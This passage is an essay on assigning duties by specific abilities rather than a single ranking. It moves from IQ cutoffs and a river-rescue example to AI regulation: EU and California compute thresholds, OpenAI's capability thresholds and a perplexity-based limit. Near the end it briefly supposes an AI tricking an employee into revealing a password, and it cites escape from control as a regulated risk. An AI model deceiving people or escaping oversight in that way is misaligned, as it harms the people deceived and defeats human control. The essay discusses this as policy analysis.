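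One compromise is to let the score decide clear cases and consider other evidence in close ones. Hall's lawyers conceded that a state could end its inquiry if a prisoner scored above 75, and few people would want a long hearing for a prisoner who had always scored above 100. Smith's scores were too close to the cutoff to decide his case, so the court needed evidence about his abilities. It also needed a judgement about how much those abilities affected his culpability, which neither an IQ test nor a test of daily skills could supply.

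## Can obligations be assigned without ranking agents on one scale?

The trial judge in Joseph Smith's case ended up asking what Smith in particular could and could not do. We can assign obligations the same way, by listing the abilities each duty requires and seeing who has them, instead of ranking agents and giving the most duties to those at the top. Interpreting for a deaf patient requires knowing sign language, however intelligent the interpreter is, while keeping a secret requires hardly any special ability.

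Ability alone still doesn't create a duty, so it also matters who caused the problem, who made a promise, who relies on whom and how great a burden helping would be. The capacity principle can still apply under this method, but "best able" to help then means best able to do that particular task.

### Three people at a river

Suppose a child is clinging to a rock in a fast river and can hold on for perhaps ten minutes. Emergency services are twenty minutes away. The recluse, the leader and the swimmer from the earlier examples could each be on the bank, along with some picnickers who have a rope.

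The recluse can tell from the movement of the water that a rescuer must go in at a bend upstream and let the current carry him to the rock. If he starts anywhere else, the current will sweep him past it. About ten people must then pull him and the child back with the rope. The leader can get the picnickers to do this, but she can't tell where the rescuer should go in. The swimmer could reach the rock from the bend, but he wouldn't know to start there and isn't good at organising strangers. The recluse and the leader can't swim.

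| Situation | Recluse | Leader | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them is there | Phone for help and call out to the child | Phone for help and ask whether any picnicker can swim or knows the river | Phone for help and look for a safer way to reach the child |
| All three are there and trust one another | Point out the bend | Get the picnickers to hold the rope | Swim, if the risk is reasonable |
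| The others don't trust the recluse | Give them evidence they can check | Listen, and vouch for him if convinced | Look at the evidence, and swim if convinced |

When only one of them is there, that person can't save the child and so has no duty to. The swimmer would probably drown if he dived in from the nearest point. Their duties are then much the same, although their abilities are very different.

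When all three can cooperate, each owes what the others can't supply. The swimmer takes nearly all the danger, although he is neither the most intelligent nor the most powerful. If the rescue is too dangerous to demand of him, the other two have no rescue to contribute to, so they go back to phoning and looking for other help.

In the last case the recluse knows how to save the child, but the others see a mumbling stranger who wants them to walk away from the rock. He still ought to tell them about the bend and make his claim easy to check. He could throw a stick into the water there and let them watch it drift to the rock. He could also try to convince just the leader, since the others will listen to her.

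The others ought to watch the stick, because it takes only a few seconds and a life is at stake. If they refuse to look, they are largely to blame for the result. If the stick catches on a root and there is no time for a second try, perhaps nobody is to blame. The recluse isn't entitled to obedience just because he is right about the river. He might get it by claiming to be a lifeguard, but the swimmer would then be risking his life because of a lie.

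### When nobody can do it alone

If people have a duty to do only what they can, and none of the three could save the child alone, it is hard to say whose duty it was. *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher, 2014) discusses a real case from 2011, in which a motorcyclist lay trapped under a burning car. Passers-by tried to lift the car with too few people before eight of them managed it together. The paper also quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who imagined bystanders watching one person beat another to death. Held argued in 1970 that if two or more of them could very probably have stopped the attacker without serious injury, we would hold the group responsible for failing to act.

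One answer is that each person had a duty only to do their own part. According to Schwenkenbecher's *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, Derek Parfit thought that each passer-by ought to contribute if she believes enough others will. But if everyone expects the others to walk away, nobody has that duty, and they can all leave without doing wrong. Even if some people did break a duty to contribute, nobody broke a duty to save the motorcyclist, because on this view nobody had one. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith acknowledges this problem but thinks the approach is still worth accepting.

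Schwenkenbecher answers that the passers-by have the duty jointly, much as two people play a duet, without forming a new agent. Each person must first find out whether they can do the job together. If they can, each must do their part. If they can't yet, each must try to make it possible or help in some other way, whichever looks more likely to succeed.

Doing one's part can mean doing nothing. Suppose a heavy table has room for only two lifters and three people are available. They can't all have a duty to lift, and it would be arbitrary to pick a pair in advance. Schwenkenbecher says the three have a joint duty to see that two of them lift and the third keeps out of the way.

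She calls it strict joint necessity when a task needs everyone available, as the river rescue needs all three main characters. She calls it wide joint necessity when there are more people than the task needs, as with vaccinating enough of a population to stop a disease. In the second case, extra people can make success much more likely, even though people may think they owe less because others can take their place. Suppose it takes at least ten people to pull the rope, and each picnicker has a 90 per cent chance of holding on. With exactly ten picnickers, the chance that enough hold on is about 35 per cent. With twelve, it is about 89 per cent.

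The philosopher Schmid argues that strangers can be collectively to blame for not teaming up if they had the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. Until the recluse speaks, the others know that a child is in danger but have no workable plan. Once they believe him, they have a plan and can be jointly obliged to attempt the rescue. His understanding therefore gives duties to them as well as to him.

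Stephanie Collins is stricter about which groups can have duties. *Group Duties* (Gendreau, 2020), a review of her book, says that she divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Only collectives have both shared goals and a shared way of making decisions, and she holds that only they can have duties of their own. The people on the bank are not a collective. But an outline of *Beyond individualism* (Collins, 2019) says that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately.

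Schwenkenbecher's view explains more easily why it would be wrong for everyone to walk away, but on both views the recluse should speak up and the swimmer should say he is willing to go, and neither person needs to know who is more intelligent.

Schwenkenbecher (2021) argues that people with a collective obligation may sometimes use force to make others comply. But there are limits to what they may do. Taking the rope from a picnicker who won't lend it seems easy to defend, but pushing the swimmer into the river does not.

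### Is the method too demanding to use?

Matching duties to abilities takes information that people often lack, especially in an emergency, such as who can swim, who is willing to help and whether a plan will work. Strangers sometimes manage it anyway. Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* describes a morning in Perth, Australia, when a man was trapped between a train and the platform. Dozens of commuters pushed together and tilted the train far enough to free him. Ranking them by intelligence would have taken longer and would not have shown how many people were needed.

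The objection has more force against large groups. Schwenkenbecher accepts that problems such as global poverty don't allow conclusions as clear as those about small emergencies, because people can't talk to everyone involved or be sure what others will do. Institutions can help by deciding in advance who is responsible. If a town employs a lifeguard, nobody on the beach has to work out who should go in first.

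People might also avoid duties by staying incapable. The swimmer wouldn't have to risk his life if he had never learned to swim. Schwenkenbecher's duty to create the conditions for joint ability is a partial reply. People who live beside a dangerous river can foresee an accident, so together they ought to make sure that some of them can swim and that there is a rope. They don't all have to learn, and the duty is stronger when the training is less demanding. It is reasonable to ask most people to spend a day learning first aid, but not ten years becoming a surgeon.

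People will still have some reason to stay incapable, since nobody can have a duty to acquire every useful skill. Ranking agents on one scale has a similar problem, because if duties rose with intelligence, clever people would have a reason to hide their intelligence.

### Do burdens need a single scale?

The most difficult part of the method is comparing how heavily a duty would burden different people. Suppose two people could swim to the rock, but one has a weak heart and the other would miss a job interview. The one with the interview should go. If one would miss an interview and the other her daughter's wedding, the answer is less obvious, but someone still has to go. The philosopher Schulz treats dividing a collective duty into individual contributions as a matter of distributive justice, so the division should be fair to the rescuers as well as get the child rescued.

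To compare every possible burden, we would need something like a single scale. It would rank the burdens that particular tasks place on particular people, not the people's abilities. Suppose pulling the rope would reduce the leader's well-being by three units and the swimmer's by one, while giving orders to strangers would reduce hers by one and his by five. The swimmer is then the better choice for the rope and the leader for the orders, so which of them ranks higher depends on the task.

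We could still add up all of a person's duties over a lifetime and use the totals to rank people on a single scale. Someone rich, healthy, charming and clever would probably rank high because so many tasks would be easy for them. But we would have to match duties to people before we could add them up, so we couldn't use the totals to decide who should swim out to a drowning child today. The totals would also depend on luck, such as living near a river where children often fall in.

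Fairness also depends on how much each person does in total. If one man can always make the rescue with the least burden to himself, he will end up making every rescue. His neighbours might then owe him something in return, such as paying for his equipment or looking after his children while he trains.

### Why laws use simpler measures

A regulator can't hold an inquiry to decide each duty of each company, so it needs a measure that is easy to take and hard to dispute. This is partly why American states liked IQ cutoffs. For AI, the usual measure has been the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

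These laws place duties on developers, not on AI systems. When a model crosses a threshold, the company that built it acquires obligations. The principle that duties should match abilities supports this, because the company can test the model, change it or keep it off the market.

As passed in 2024, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters (adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, though the extra text alone would not show that the model had become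 dangerous.

The developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the amendments of July 2026 delayed many other duties but left those for the largest models in place. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

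The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and autonomy, the tools it can use and how many customers it has. This list is closer to a capability profile, although several criteria measure size or popularity.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, using revenue as a proxy for a company's ability to carry them out. These developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. California therefore selects models by computation, as a proxy for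 their abilities, but lets developers decide which abilities matter and what level is too high.

### Thresholds for separate abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such thresholds separately for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create new routes. A model can reach either level in one area without reaching it in the others.

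On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity.

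Two imaginary systems show where each rule fails. The first is excellent at hacking and poor at everything else, and a small firm trained it with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The second is an ordinary chatbot except that it is extremely good at persuasion, and a large company trained it with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Hacking specialist | Persuasion specialist |
|---|---|---|
| EU computation threshold | Misses it | Catches it, because of its size |
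| EU wider criteria | Might catch it, if it counts as general-purpose | Not needed |
| California's SB 53 | Misses it | Catches it, because of its size |
| OpenAI's tracked areas | Would catch it | Would miss the persuasion |

Even with more computation, the hacking specialist might not fall under either law, because both apply to models with a broad range of uses, and a system that does one thing extremely well may not count as general-purpose. The European Commission would also have to notice it, and a secret system with no customers would score low on the criteria that measure popularity.

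Even rules that apply to the persuasion specialist may not address its persuasion. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain other crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control. It doesn't mention political persuasion, so the developer's framework might not either. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by watching for misuse after release. Those terms bind customers but don't require OpenAI to withhold a model that is too persuasive. Developers can choose to include persuasion in their frameworks, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

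Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations. A system that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at deceiving people might get into a company's network by tricking an employee into revealing a password, even if it fell below both thresholds.

A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. According to Fortune, the 2025 update to OpenAI's framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework again.

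### A return to one number

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits based largely on a single measure, perplexity, which its *People must remain in control of the future* calls "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and its perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

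In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his proposal that developers commit to staying within common limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. If new abilities emerge mainly from better prediction, perplexity could give an early warning of abilities nobody had thought to test.

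But perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model has, and Pachocki himself notes that it misses the large gains from training models to reason step by step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. The hacking specialist could therefore have the same perplexity as a harmless model if it learned to hack in later training.

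Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also respond by putting more effort into other methods.

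OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is much easier to defend than using it alone. A measure that is easy to compute can help a regulator decide which models to examine first, as long as tests of separate abilities then determine what their developers must do. This first step would still miss small, specialized models. Regulators could address this by requiring any developer, however small, to report a dangerous ability it finds in its own system, since the developer may be the only one who knows about it.
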